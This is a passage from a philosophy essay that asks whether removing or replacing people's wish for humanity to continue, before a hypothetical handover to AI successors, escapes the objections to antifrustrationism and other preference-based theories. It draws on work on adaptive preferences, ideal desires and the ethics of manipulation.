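If the "existence" of a desire means whether someone has it at any time in her life, the planners can't affect it, because people already have the wish. The wish therefore counts, and the planners should judge A to be better than C by at least 1,000. But "existence" might instead mean whether someone has the desire at the handover. The planners do control that, so they would have to leave the wish out. If they leave out frustrations as well as satisfactions, A, B and C all score 0 for the hundred people's wish.

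Planners who own a drug that could remove the wish could then ignore the wish, even if they never use the drug, while planners without the drug would have to count it in full. This is bizarre, because people with more power over others' minds would have fewer wishes to take into account. A defender of the theory should clearly adopt the first meaning, but because it gives the better verdict, not because the theory requires it.

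Even so, the theory has odd implications for D. The planners can't count the new wish as a benefit, because whether it exists depends on them. But each of the hundred people can, if she has no control over what the planners do. So she should think beforehand that D would be better for her than C, while the planners should think the two would be equally good for her. Dietz calls this a weird kind of paternalism. He also finds it implausible that a person's lifetime well-being could differ from one judge to another when the judges agree on everything that happens in her life.

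Dale Dorsey avoids some of these problems by making a claim about reasons instead of well-being. He proposes that you have a self-interested reason to do something only if it would promote what you want independently of doing it. Dietz suggests that the proposal could extend to our reasons for helping others. The planners would then have a reason to let humanity continue, because people want this independently of the planners' choice. They would have no such reason to choose C, because it doesn't bring about anything people want, or D, because people want AI systems to succeed humanity only if the planners make them want it.

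Of the theories so far, this one separates fulfilment from removal most clearly. It counts whether humanity continues, rather than whether people are satisfied or free from frustration, so removing the wish can't substitute for granting it.

Dorsey's proposal has two main problems. He accepts that acquiring new satisfied desires can make people better off, so he has to say that someone may have no self-interested reason to do what would be best for her. In his variation on Arneson's pill, an athlete with Olympic ambitions could take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he would easily achieve. Dorsey thinks that taking the pill would be a terrible tragedy, even if it made the athlete better off. Dietz replies that if taking the pill seems a tragedy, that is because it seems to make the athlete worse off.

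The other problem is that nobody would ever have a self-interested reason to change what she wants. Yu gives the example of a man who badly wants to be taller but can't grow, and so seems to have a reason to become content with his height. This case doesn't undermine the verdict on the handover, because people could fulfill the wish for humanity to continue.

In another of Yu's cases, a woman wants to eat Japanese food, and could. She has never tried Burmese food, but if she did, she would come to want it much more than she wants Japanese food. Yu thinks she has some reason to try it, even though she could have what she already wants. If so, the planners might have some reason to replace people's wish with a much stronger one that the handover would fulfil. It doesn't follow that they would have a reason to leave people with no wish at all.

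### Removal without a new wish

Preference-affecting views also follow Barry. On these views, it is good to fulfil the preferences people have, but neutral to create new fulfilled ones. St. Jules gets these views by applying to preferences rules that philosophers have proposed about people. Under presentism, only the people or preferences that exist now matter. Under necessitarianism, only those that will exist whatever we choose matter.

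Both versions make substitution pointless. The wish for AI systems to succeed humanity doesn't exist yet and will exist only if the planners choose D, so fulfilling it adds no value. D then scores the same as C however strong the new wish is. St. Jules also mentions a hybrid that adds preference-affecting reasons to those of the total view. If we add the scores, and the hundred people's existing wish is the only one that counts twice, A rises from +2,500 to +3,500. The new wish would then need a strength of more than 35, rather than 25, to put D ahead. St. Jules rejects the hybrid because it would still let a strong enough new wish override what someone cares about.

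Pure removal is a harder test because it creates no new wish to disqualify. A necessitarian has to decide whether the wish in question will exist whatever the planners choose, which depends on what a wish is. Suppose a woman spends 40 years wanting humanity to continue. If this is one long wish, it counts, because she already has it and so it exists in all four options. But it may instead be a series of 40 wishes, one for each year. If the planners could remove her wish after 30 years, the last ten exist only if they decide not to. The necessitarian then has to ignore those ten, as he would ignore people who might never be born.

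The table gives the necessitarian scores for the hundred people if the removal happens after 30 years and the handover in year 35. Each person's wish for a single year has a strength of 0.25, so the first 30 years come to 750. D scores the same as C throughout.

| What a wish is, and when it counts | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One lasting wish, which counts for nothing if lost | +1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
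| One lasting wish, which counts even if lost | +1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Yearly wishes, judged by humanity's later fate | +750 | −750 | −750 |
| Yearly wishes, judged by what happens in that year | +750 | +750 | +750 |

If the wish is one lasting thing, A is better than C even if a lost wish counts for nothing. This is an improvement on antifrustrationism, under which removal was objectionable only if lost wishes counted. If the wish is a series, the result depends on whether the handover can frustrate the wishes of earlier years. If it can, A is still best, although an early removal would lose very little, as on the yearly count.

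In the last row, the preference-affecting view provides no protection. Humanity exists during the first 30 years in every option, so the wishes people have in those years are always fulfilled, and later wishes don't count. On this view, granting the wish, removing it and overriding it are therefore equally good. As with the planners who own a drug, the possibility of removing the wish is enough to make B harmless.

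We ordinarily speak of a wish as something that lasts. We would say the Welsh grandmother has had the same wish for her language since she was a girl, even though she was asleep for a third of that time. Fehige's account of preferences also fits this view, because it depends on the attitude someone would take if she had the matter fully in mind, and people can be disposed to take an attitude for decades. But philosophers don't always count wishes this way. Parfit's addict has about 14,600 desires, one for each morning, though we could equally say she has a single desire for a daily dose. And if a woman wants humanity to continue for religious reasons at twenty and because of her grandchildren at sixty, it isn't obvious whether she has kept one wish or acquired another. Treating wishes as lasting seems more natural, but it is uncomfortable for the value of humanity's survival to depend on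 how we count them.

Comparing the removal of a wish to the killing of a person doesn't show that removal is bad. On a person-affecting view, killing a happy person can be bad for her because she loses the rest of her life, and creating another happy person doesn't make up for this. But a person has a future to lose and usually wants to live, whereas nothing is bad for a wish. Any loss must be a loss to the person who had the wish, and whether she loses anything is the point in dispute.

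Preference-affecting views also have trouble with future preferences. Presentists give no weight to what people will want later, so they can't explain why it is prudent for someone to save money she doesn't yet care about. Necessitarians can explain this, but they ignore the next generation's unmet wishes because that generation might never exist. Ignoring those wishes helps A, but it would help A just as much if the next generation's lives were going to be miserable.

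St. Jules allows for asymmetric views, on which extra bad lives make things worse. Suppose we count the next generation's frustrated wishes but not its fulfilled ones. A then scores +500 on the lasting-wish view. Adding one more generation of the same kind lowers A's score to 0, which equals C's score if lost wishes count for nothing, and adding two lowers it to −500. Giving future suffering this weight brings back the antifrustrationist's case for ending humanity.

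### Equally good or incommensurate?

Dietz lists both Fehige and Handfield as defenders of versions of antifrustrationism, but their views differ in a way that matters for option C. Fehige holds that, other things equal, having a satisfied desire is as good as not having the desire at all. In *Absent Desires*, Handfield (2011) argues that the two are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. He also separates the two views in *A good exit*, where he cites Fehige for pessimistic theories, on which typical extra lives make things worse, and his earlier paper for theories on which populations of different people are equal in value or incomparable.

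If Handfield is right, step 5 of the removal argument is false, because removal followed by a handover is neither as good as granting the wish nor worse. As with the careers of poet and philosopher, a small advantage needn't make one option better than the other, so A and C may remain incommensurate even after we add all 500 of the next generation's unmet wishes to A.

This protection for A has a drawback, which John Broome calls "greedy neutrality". If adding a fulfilled wish is neutral in this sense, adding it together with something bad may be no worse than adding neither. Likewise, adding it together with something good may be no better than adding neither. If planners found a cure for half of the next generation's frustrations, A would be better than before but might still be no better than C. Handfield argues that his own view avoids this problem. To the extent that he is right, a defender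 of A can't rely on fulfilled wishes to stop the next generation's 500 from making A worse than C.

Handfield's claim is about a desire that "does not exist at all", but the hundred people in option C had their wish for years before they lost it. So the claim, like Fehige's thesis, applies to C only if losing a wish is the same as never having had it.

If it does apply, planners who care only about value have no reason to prefer A to C or C to A, and could presumably choose either. St. Jules makes a similar complaint about the suggestion that Arneson's lives before and after the pill are too different to compare. If they were, we would have no reason to stop someone from giving him the pill. Arneson wrote that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be "neither glad nor sad" for the friend's sake. But many people would be sad if a friend lost interest in everyone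 he loved, and a theory on which they have no reason to be sad on his behalf doesn't explain what is wrong with removal.

### How the theories compare

The table gives lost wishes no weight, which favours C, and leaves out the successors' own wishes. The preference-affecting scores are necessitarian. Dorsey's proposal is about reasons, so its entries show which options the planners have a reason to choose. The entries for Handfield's view compare each option with C on the hundred people's wishes alone, and treat a frustrated wish as worse than no wish.

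| View | A. Humanity continues | B. Handover, wish intact | C. Removal, then handover | D. Substitution, then handover | Price of the view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antifrustrationism | −500 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 | Ending humanity is better than letting it continue, and a perfect life is no better than none |
| Total preference view | +2,500 | −1,000 | 0 | +1,000 | Strong implanted wishes or enough satisfied successors can outweigh everything people now want |
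| Preference-affecting, one lasting wish | +1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 | The next generation's misery wouldn't count against creating it |
| Preference-affecting, yearly wishes judged year by year | +750 | +750 | +750 | +750 | If planners could remove a wish, they may as well override it |
| Dietz's choice-relative view, for planners who must count existing wishes | +1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 | How well off people are depends on who is judging |
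| Dorsey's proposal | a reason | no reason | no reason | no reason | People may have no reason to do what is best for them, and never have a reason to change what they want |
| Handfield's view | incommensurate | worse | – | incommensurate | Value gives planners no reason to grant the wish instead of removing it |

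## Is losing the wish an adaptive preference?

In an old fable, a fox jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and walks away saying they were sour. His indifference is an adaptive preference, meaning one that someone forms or gives up because of limits on what they can get. It is better evidence that the grapes were out of reach than that they weren't good for him.

People can adapt to much worse things than missing a snack. A woman whose father never let her go to school may say at fifty that she doesn't mind being unable to read. In Zinke's harsher example, Ben is starving. Most of us would give him food, but if all that matters is that preferences match the facts, persuading him to welcome death would be just as good.

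Antifrustrationism seems to have the same fault. A woman who has all the books she wants and a woman who has stopped wanting to read both score 0 on reading, so contentment and resignation apparently count the same on this view. If the hundred people in option C have stopped caring about humanity's future in the way the fox stopped caring about grapes, their indifference is a poor reason to think they would lose nothing from a handover.

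Antifrustrationists can partly answer this. On Fehige's account, what someone prefers depends on the attitude she would take if she had the matter fully in mind. Suppose a neighbour offers to teach the woman to read, and once she seriously imagines it, she finds she would love to. Then she has wanted to read all along, and her wish has been frustrated for decades, however calm she felt. Similarly, planners who merely kept people too busy to think about the future wouldn't remove their wish for humanity to continue. A handover would still frustrate that wish, and the full 1,000 would count against it.

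The objection therefore applies only to people who would turn the offer down. An example from Heathwood may explain our unease about them. He imagines twins, one of whom loves background music in waiting rooms while the other loves Mozart, and argues that they are equally well off if they want and enjoy their music equally. Someone who finds the first twin's life lacking may be judging it by something other than how well off he is, such as excellence or dignity. We could likewise say that a woman who has no wish to read, even on reflection, is well off but that her life lacks something we care about. Fehige can't say this, because he holds that only preferences count.

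### Disregarding preferences with a bad history

The usual fix is to disregard preferences formed in the wrong way, for instance through brainwashing or deprivation. Heathwood rejects this, arguing that calling a desire "inauthentic" can only mean that it conflicts with many of the person's other desires. But even if we accept the fix, it does little to help antifrustrationism.

On the total preference view, all of option D's 1,000 points come from fulfilling the new wish for AI systems to succeed humanity. If planners implanted that wish by a method that disqualifies it, D loses those points and is no better than C.

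Under antifrustrationism, the new wish scored 0 because it was fulfilled, so disregarding it doesn't change the score. Option C removes the original wish without replacing it, so there is no tainted preference to disregard, and the score is also 0.

The repair can even help the planners. D was riskier than C only because the AI systems might fail and frustrate the implanted wish. If that wish doesn't count, neither does its frustration, so D is as safe as C.

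Disregarding the implanted wish protects humanity in one situation. On the permanent count, which counts lost wishes in full, planners who had already carried out the substitution in D had to go ahead with the handover, because cancelling would frustrate the new wish. If that wish doesn't count, cancelling results in a loss of 500 and going ahead in a loss of 1,000, so they should cancel. But if lost wishes count for nothing, going ahead results in no loss.

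### Counting the wish people would have had

A stronger repair is to count what people would want if nobody had conditioned them. The philosopher Michael Tooley proposed something like this in *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), while discussing when it is wrong to kill. In his first version, having a right to something means roughly that if you want it, others ought not to deprive you of it. This explains why nobody violates your rights by destroying your old sofa at your request. But it also implies that nobody violates a man's rights by enslaving him after conditioning him to want slavery, which seems plainly wrong.

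Tooley therefore adds that others can also violate someone's right to X if that person would now want X were they not emotionally unbalanced, temporarily unconscious, or "conditioned to desire the absence of X." He admits that it is unclear exactly how to word this.

Taken literally, the clause covers option D but not option C. In D, planners have conditioned people to want AI systems to take humanity's place, and so to want humanity to end. In C, people have no wish either way. It would be odd if this difference mattered, because it also seems wrong to enslave a man whom somebody has made indifferent to slavery. In another of Tooley's examples, somebody gives a man a drug that causes temporary depression, waits until he says he wishes he were dead, and then kills him. Like the planners in C, the killer uses a drug to create the attitude he then relies on. But the man's depression would have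 passed and he would have wanted to live again, whereas the planners' drug need not wear off.

Tooley's clause is about rights, and it isn't obvious that anyone has a right to humanity's continuation, since that would be a right to have other people bear children. To use his idea here, we have to turn it into the claim about value that a wish someone would now have if they hadn't been conditioned counts as frustrated when it isn't fulfilled. On this view, which I'll call the counterfactual count, C scores −1,000, the same as B, if all hundred people would still want humanity to continue had nobody drugged them. Removing the wish then doesn't improve the score, even if lost wishes don't count in themselves.

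Changing the claim from rights to value creates a problem. Suppose a smoker pays a hypnotist to rid him of his craving, and it works. Without the treatment, he would still want cigarettes. If we count the wishes he would have had, he has a frustrated wish to smoke for the rest of his life, and by that measure he is no better off than if he had kept the craving. Tooley's claim about rights avoids this problem, because the smoker waived his right by asking for the treatment.

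A defender could exempt conditioning that people ask for, but that exemption wouldn't cover parents who train a toddler out of wanting to bite his sister. The toddler doesn't consent, yet nobody thinks he is worse off as an adult for not having bitten her. To handle both cases, a defender has to count conditioning that distorts what someone wants differently from upbringing that shapes or improves it. Antifrustrationism provides no basis for this distinction because it compares only amounts of frustration.

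### Boonin's ideal desires

David Boonin's *A Defense of Abortion* (2002) contains a more detailed account of the desires people would have in better conditions. Boonin distinguishes a person's actual desires from her ideal desires, which are roughly those she would have if she were calm, rational and accurately informed. Beckwith's *Defending Abortion Philosophically* describes two of Boonin's examples. In one, someone reaches for a glass of water without knowing that it contains poison. She actually wants to drink it, but her ideal desire is to leave it alone, because she wants to live much more than she wants to quench her thirst. In the other, a teenager called Hans wants to die after his girlfriend leaves him, but his ideal desire is to live.

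In both examples, the ideal desire derives from other things the person wants, as Boonin's definition requires. He defines ideal desires as "simply the content of actual desires corrected" for the distorting effects of imperfect circumstances (quoted in Flannagan 2009, *Boonin’s Defense of the Sentience Criterion*). According to a review of his book, also titled *A Defense of Abortion*, Boonin attributes no desire of any kind to a being that has no actual desires.

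This gives a more principled reason to count some missing wishes. Planners might drug the Welsh grandmother so that she no longer wants humanity to continue, but still wants people to speak Welsh in a hundred years and her grandson to have children. If we correct for the drug, these remaining wishes would lead her back to the one she lost, so we can reasonably count it as hers. The same reasoning gives us no reason to count the toddler's lost wish to bite, because nothing he wants as a man would lead him back to it.

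The protection depends on the desires that remain. Planners who also removed her love of Welsh and her hopes for her grandson would leave little to correct. So on Boonin's definition a more thorough removal can do less harm, which is hard to accept. Flannagan also cites Thomas Carson's criticisms of defining ideal desires in this way, which Flannagan considers powerful.

It also matters what we correct for. Zinke quotes Richard Arneson's definition of a person's ideal preferences as those she would have after thorough deliberation, in a calm mood, with full information and no errors of reasoning. If people stopped wanting humanity to continue because somebody told them that later generations would all be miserable, accurate information might restore the wish. But a drug can remove a concern without removing any information. A woman who took it could read every relevant book, reason perfectly,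 and still not care. To count her missing wish, we have to correct for the drug itself, which ordinary tests of clear thinking don't do.

### Is this still antifrustrationism?

The counterfactual count contradicts Fehige's thesis for people someone has conditioned, because a missing wish of strength 10 can score −10 while a fulfilled one scores 0. The count is also hard to reconcile with Fehige's remark that what matters about preferences is that they don't have a frustrated existence, because a wish that nobody has doesn't exist at all.

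The revised view would keep much of the original. Fulfilling a wish would still add no value, so Kate would gain nothing from the pill that makes her want a red tree. A wish that nobody would have had under any upbringing would still not count. This view might be called a negative theory of ideal preferences, and it is reasonable for someone drawn to antifrustrationism by examples like Kate's. But someone who likes antifrustrationism because it deals only with wishes people actually have can't accept the revision.

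Counting suppressed wishes also affects option A. Ordinary schooling, advertising and poverty often make people lose wishes. Suppose that if the next generation hadn't grown up expecting so little, its members would have had extra unmet wishes with a strength of 6 each. Counting these lowers A from −500 to −1,100, which is worse than C's −1,000. If we count the wishes that planners suppress, we need a good reason to exclude those that poverty suppresses.

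### In defence of sour grapes

Many adaptive preferences are sensible, so an objection that condemned all of them would be too broad. Suppose a violinist loses two fingers in an accident and, after a bad year, stops wanting to perform and becomes a contented teacher. Her new preference is adaptive because she gave up her wish in response to a limit on what she could do, but few of her friends would think she should have kept wanting to perform.

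Some people try to bring about this sort of change in advance. Stoics try to stop wanting things they can't control, and Buddhists practise letting go of craving. A philosophy that keeps people from wanting the impossible may be wrong, but it would be strange to reject it just because it makes them want less.

Zinke mentions two proposals for separating acceptable adaptation from the fox's kind. The first, for which she cites Jon Elster and Luc Bovens, distinguishes deliberate from unconscious adaptation. The violinist can describe what she has lost and how she came to terms with it, whereas the fox has to misjudge the grapes for his change of heart to work. The second, from Donald Bruckner, concerns preference changes that the person "reflectively endorsed". Zinke also cites Bruckner to support the idea that someone like Ann, the girl with the terrible voice, should adapt her own preferences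 and stop wanting to be a pop star.

Heathwood thinks people often gain from learning to love fine food and symphonies, but he similarly allows that someone who will never be able to afford either is probably better off continuing to like mashed potatoes. This is advice against acquiring a wish, and an antifrustrationist would agree with it.

However, acceptance may change less than it appears to. If a surgeon could give the violinist her fingers back, she might be overjoyed. That would suggest she never stopped preferring to play and lost only the longing and the distress. Her wish would then still be frustrated on Fehige's account. A hedonist would say that acceptance had made her much better off, but an antifrustrationist could count it as an improvement only if she had really become indifferent to playing.

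### Adults who give up the wish

Suppose a woman reads Handfield's argument that the end of humanity need not be a catastrophe. She argues about it with her friends for a year, reads the replies, and concludes that humanity needn't go on. Nobody has limited her options, and she would defend the change if asked. She would still want humanity to continue if she had never read the argument, but reading an argument doesn't distort what she wants. None of the tests gives a reason to count the wish she has lost.

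If all hundred people changed their minds like this, C would score 0 and A −500, and the objection from adaptive preferences would give no reason to prefer A. Someone who still preferred A would need another reason, such as the good lives of later generations. This conclusion holds only if people are free to keep their old view after the year of argument. If everyone who disagreed had to repeat the year, their eventual agreement would mean little.

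Now suppose people hear every day that AI systems will succeed humanity whatever anyone does, and seventy of the hundred say that they no longer care. We could ask those seventy whether they would want the handover called off if that were still possible. If forty say yes, those forty have lost hope but still have the wish. Together with the thirty who never said they had stopped caring, seventy people have the wish, so C scores −700 instead of the −300 that the first answers suggested. This puts C below A while counting only wishes that people have.

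The remaining thirty are like the fox, because they don't want the handover called off even when they imagine that it could be. How we should treat them depends on whether they were right that the handover was inevitable. If they were right, A was never an option, and the only alternative to losing the wish was to keep it and have it frustrated. In that case these thirty are like the violinist, and it is hard to see what good it would do for them to keep minding.

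If the handover could have been stopped, they gave up the wish because of a false belief. Correcting that belief might restore the wish, in which case Boonin's approach would count it and C would score −1,000. But it might not, because people who have believed something for ten years often keep the attitudes it gave them after learning it was false.

The handover can also become inevitable because people believe it is. If each person stops objecting because the others have stopped, nobody prevents a handover that they could easily have prevented together. This is a problem for Zinke's Preference Principle, which permits changing people's preferences when those preferences are impossible to satisfy. Planners could first make the handover impossible to stop, and the principle would then permit them to change people's wish for humanity to continue.

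### A generation raised without the wish

The hardest case involves no change of mind at all. Suppose teachers and parents bring up a hundred children who never come to want humanity to continue. The children learn history and biology and know perfectly well that there could be people in the year 3000. They just don't care whether there are, and they still don't care when they are grown up and have the matter fully in mind. Then the handover takes place. (Their parents' wish may still count against it, but planners could wait until the parents' generation was one that hadn't cared either.)

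Most of the protections against removal don't apply to these children. They have no tainted preference for us to disregard. They never wanted to keep the wish, and they haven't lost it, so it makes no difference how we count lost wishes. Under antifrustrationism, the handover scores 0, while letting humanity continue still scores −500.

Beckwith, an opponent of abortion, uses a similar sequence of cases against Boonin. He begins with Patrick Lee's example of a slave whose masters have indoctrinated him to believe he has no interests. Hans used to want to live and will probably want to again, but Beckwith's version of the slave has never wanted a right to life and may never want one. Boonin could reply that the slave would have wanted it without the indoctrination. So Beckwith imagines a scientist who alters the brain of a fetus before it can have any desires, so that the person it becomes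 can never want liberty. He thinks the scientist wrongs the fetus, and that a theory that bases rights on desires can't explain why.

Boonin might answer that the grown person has plenty of actual desires, and that the alteration distorts them. But she never had any other desires, so it is unclear what these are a distortion of.

The children raised without the wish are in a better position than Beckwith's fetus, because they grow up with ordinary human interests. *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence* (DeGrazia, 2003) describes Boonin's view that people form an "ideal dispositional desire" to go on living from the desires they actually have. Some of the children may form an ideal desire for humanity to continue in the same way. Imagine a girl who writes songs and hopes that people will sing them long after she is dead. Nobody taught her to connect this with the survival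 of the species, but if she thought clearly about it, she would see that her hope depends on there being people to sing. Her brother likes swimming and seeing his friends, and nothing he wants requires anyone to be alive in two hundred years. A handover would therefore frustrate an ideal desire of hers but none of his.

To count the brother's missing wish as well, we would have to ask what he would have wanted if he had grown up differently, and the answer depends on which upbringing we choose. In the table, each missing wish has strength 10. The figure of 69 comes from the American survey in which about 69% of respondents called extinction bad, and the other figures are invented.

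| Upbringing we compare with | How many would have had the wish | Handover | Humanity continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The one they had | 0 | 0 | −500 |
| No teaching about humanity's future either way | 20 | −200 | −500 |
| One typical of people today | 69 | −690 | −500 |
| One that makes humanity's survival a sacred duty | 100 | −1,000 | −500 |

The handover comes out ahead in the first two rows and behind in the last two. People today also learned their concern for humanity from somebody, so today's upbringing isn't obviously the normal one. If an upbringing that leaves out the wish counts as conditioning, one that instils it may too. Boonin requires anyone who draws a moral line to give a reason for it that isn't "merely an ad hoc device" for reaching the conclusion they want. Choosing the third row because the handover comes out behind there would fail that test.

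Tooley's theory, like Boonin's, protects the children less the more thoroughly the teachers shape their thinking. Tooley holds that others can violate someone's right to a thing only if that person has the concepts needed to want it. The swimmer has those concepts, so an extended version of Tooley's clause about conditioning could protect him. It couldn't if the teachers had also kept him from ever forming the idea of a human future.

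Tooley considers a small child who is due to inherit an estate but may not yet understand what an estate is. He is inclined to say that she has no right to it yet but will have one when she is mature, and that nobody else has a right to it in the meantime. Similarly, we might say that planners shouldn't settle humanity's future before the children are old enough to have a view about it. But this only delays the problem, because in our example the children grow up and think humanity's future doesn't matter.

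Beckwith's own solution is to stop basing rights on desires. He thinks killing or damaging a human being is wrong because it deprives her of goods that her nature directs her to achieve, whether or not she wants them. If caring about humanity's future were one of those goods, the teachers would have deprived the children of it. But the desire for liberty is a more plausible example of such a good, because a person who can't want to be free is vulnerable to every kind of abuse. The swimmer can be a loyal friend and a good doctor without ever thinking about humanity's distant future.

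It can't always be bad for people to grow up without a wish that their grandparents had. Many people today don't want their country to rule an empire, but would have wanted it to if they had gone to school in 1900. Hardly anyone thinks that these people are missing something, or that the loss of the empire has harmed them without their noticing. Anyone who thinks the children's indifference to humanity is different has to say that humanity's survival is worth wanting and the empire's wasn't. Many people would readily say so, but that is a claim about what matters apart from anyone's preferences, and Fehige's starting assumption rules out such claims.

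## When is changing the wish manipulation, and does that rule it out?

An antifrustrationist can't say that humanity's survival is worth wanting regardless of what people prefer, but she can still object to how they stop wanting it. Giving up the wish after a year of argument seems very different from losing it to a drug in the water supply. Most people would call the drugging manipulation, which is roughly influence that changes what someone wants by bypassing or misusing her capacity to judge reasons.

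### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about how to make this more precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three groups.

On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising, if they work as people imagine. It doesn't cover nagging or guilt trips, which leave the target able to deliberate. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence. Their definition covers a surgeon who tells patients that 90% survive an operation, rather than that 10% die, because he knows more will agree to it. It still leaves out a teenager who nags her parents for a phone, since she hides nothing.

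Other philosophers regard manipulation as trickery. On this view, a manipulator may induce a false belief, as a liar does, but may also induce misplaced guilt, unwarranted suspicion or too much attention to something trivial. Iago does most of this to Othello. A third group regards manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor lets a patient know that he will be upset if she refuses a drug.

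Philosophers have recently tried to connect these ideas. Robert Noggle argued in 2025 that manipulators induce mistakes, including the mistake of giving in against one's better judgement. Massimo Renzo argued the same year that manipulators exploit people's capacity to respond to reasons so that people respond badly. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work and expects a continuum with no sharp boundary.

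### Four ways to lose the wish

Suppose planners want to remove people's wish for humanity to continue. They could publish their case and answer objections. They could broadcast facts but select only the gloomy ones, about future wars and droughts. They could condition people by pairing talk of later generations with something unpleasant until the subject repels them. Or they could alter people's brains with surgery or a drug.

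| Method | Does it bypass reason? | Is it trickery? | Is it pressure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open argument | No | No, if the planners believe their argument | Only if dissenters pay a price |
| Selective framing | Partly, since people may not notice the selection | Yes, if the overall picture misleads | No |
| Conditioning | Yes | Depends on whether the new attitude is faulty | Only if people know they can avoid the unpleasantness by changing |
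| Direct alteration of the brain | Yes | Depends on whether the new attitude is faulty | No |

The planners might defend selective framing by saying that every description of the future has to leave something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence by pointing out that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival job applicant out of the door.

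On some versions of the trickery account, someone manipulates people only if she tries to give them attitudes she considers faulty. A sincere antifrustrationist sees nothing faulty in being indifferent to humanity's future, so, oddly, she could drug a reservoir without manipulating anybody. On other versions, the attitude must really be faulty, and whether indifference is faulty depends on whether humanity's continuation is worth wanting. To condemn the drug as manipulation without settling that question, an antifrustrationist needs the idea that manipulation bypasses reason.

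### Change that people permit

Another approach is to ask people which changes they accept. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They focus mainly on AI systems that recommend songs or videos and may alter the tastes they are supposed to serve.

Franklin and colleagues argue that judging a change in someone's preferences requires knowing the person's meta-preferences and preference-change preferences. Meta-preferences are about which preferences to have, such as a gambler's wish to lose his taste for gambling. Preference-change preferences are about how a preference comes about. The gambler might be glad to lose his taste for gambling by talking to a counsellor but object to his bank hypnotising him. Following Ben Colburn, they treat covert change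 as wrong because people who don't know what caused a preference can't correctly understand why they have it. They accept learning and deliberate work on one's own character as ways to change preferences.

This seems to permit open argument and forbid a secret drug. If the planners announce the drug in advance, it is no longer covert, but it can still be manipulation. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) hold that an outsider who deliberately changes someone's preferences without her permission manipulates her even if she knows what is happening.

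Permission can't be the whole test, since an aunt who argues about politics at dinner doesn't ask for it first. People's preferences about how their own preferences change help explain why this is usually acceptable, because most people don't mind an argument. But some do mind, and it seems too strict to say that the aunt manipulates them. Franklin and colleagues leave a full account of permissible change to later research, but they warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

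Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender system could ask users before showing them something that would change their preferences. They also note that the system could exploit a loophole by first changing what users want their preferences to be and then getting permission honestly. Zinke's advice to change the highest preference first has the same loophole. To close it, we have to require permission for every step, including the first.

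An antifrustrationist can count people's preferences about changes to their own preferences, but enough frustration on the other side will outweigh these, as it will other second-order preferences. To rule out manipulation altogether, she has to ask why it is wrong.

### Harm, rights and authority

Manipulation might be wrong because it makes people worse off. An antifrustrationist can accept this explanation when manipulation frustrates wishes people still have, but if she gives lost wishes no weight, she can't count the loss of the wish itself as a harm. Harm is probably not the whole explanation. If someone manipulates a friend into not going back to an abusive partner, the manipulation may be justified, but it would have been better to find an honest way to help.

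Changing the wish might also be wrong because it violates a right. Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. This easily explains why using the drug would be wrong, since people have rights over their bodies. It is less clear which right the gloomy broadcasts would infringe. An antifrustrationist can accept any such right as a limit on what planners may do, because antifrustrationism only ranks outcomes.

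The objection from authority is that a person should have the final say over her own values, and that planners who change them without her agreement take this away. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. They are nonalienation, which means that a person's deep commitments determine how her life goes, and sovereignty, which means that she has the last word. If planners used a drug to change a woman's commitments without her agreement, her life might fit the new commitments perfectly. She wouldn't be alienated from it, but she would not have had the last word about those commitments.

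Sarah Buss denies that manipulation generally undermines autonomy, because a manipulator usually relies on people to make their own choices. This is a reasonable defence of some framing, but not of using a drug, which changes people's values without their choosing anything.

Antifrustrationists can accept only part of what Enoch believes about autonomy. He thinks autonomy makes a life better, other things equal. If that is true even for people who don't care about autonomy, it contradicts Fehige's assumption that only preferences determine how good a world is. But antifrustrationists can agree that nobody may take away a person's final say, if they treat this as a limit on what people may do rather than as an additional good.

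### How strong is the limit?

She therefore replies to the charge of manipulation that option C, removal followed by a handover, may have the better outcome, but planners still mustn't bring it about by drugging people. This position is consistent, but it means giving up negative preference utilitarianism, which doesn't allow independent limits on how an outcome is brought about.

She also has to say when the limit stops applying, since most people would let an interrogator manipulate a terrorist into revealing where he has hidden a bomb. But the more generations a handover prevents, the more frustration it prevents. If the limit stops applying once manipulation prevents more than 5,000 units of frustration, and each generation would have 500, the planners would be allowed to drug people to prevent eleven generations but not ten.

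An absolute limit would avoid this, but the interrogator would then have to let the bomb go off. It would be better to let only the frustration of people who will exist anyway override the limit. This gives sensible answers in both cases, because the bomb's victims already exist, whereas the eleven generations will exist only if humanity continues. However, antifrustrationism's ranking of outcomes doesn't include this distinction, and someone who relies on the distinction in deciding what to do may wonder why it doesn't also affect which outcome is better.

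A limit on manipulation also leaves open option B, in which the planners go ahead with the handover over everyone's objections, without changing what they want. It also doesn't clearly protect children brought up without the wish, because they have no settled values for their teachers to override.

### Why forbid what is better for someone?

In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules asks what limits like these are for. If changing a man's attitudes would be better for him, someone who refuses to do it isn't refusing for his sake. A limit on her own conduct gives her no reason to stop anyone else from doing it. Yet the man presumably doesn't care who drugs him, so the limit seems to be partly about keeping her from doing wrong herself.

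St. Jules appeals to the Platinum Rule, which tells us to treat others as they would have us treat them, and which could require us to stop someone else from drugging the man. St. Jules's own solution is to deny that the change is better for the man, but an antifrustrationist can't deny this if the change reduces the man's frustration overall.

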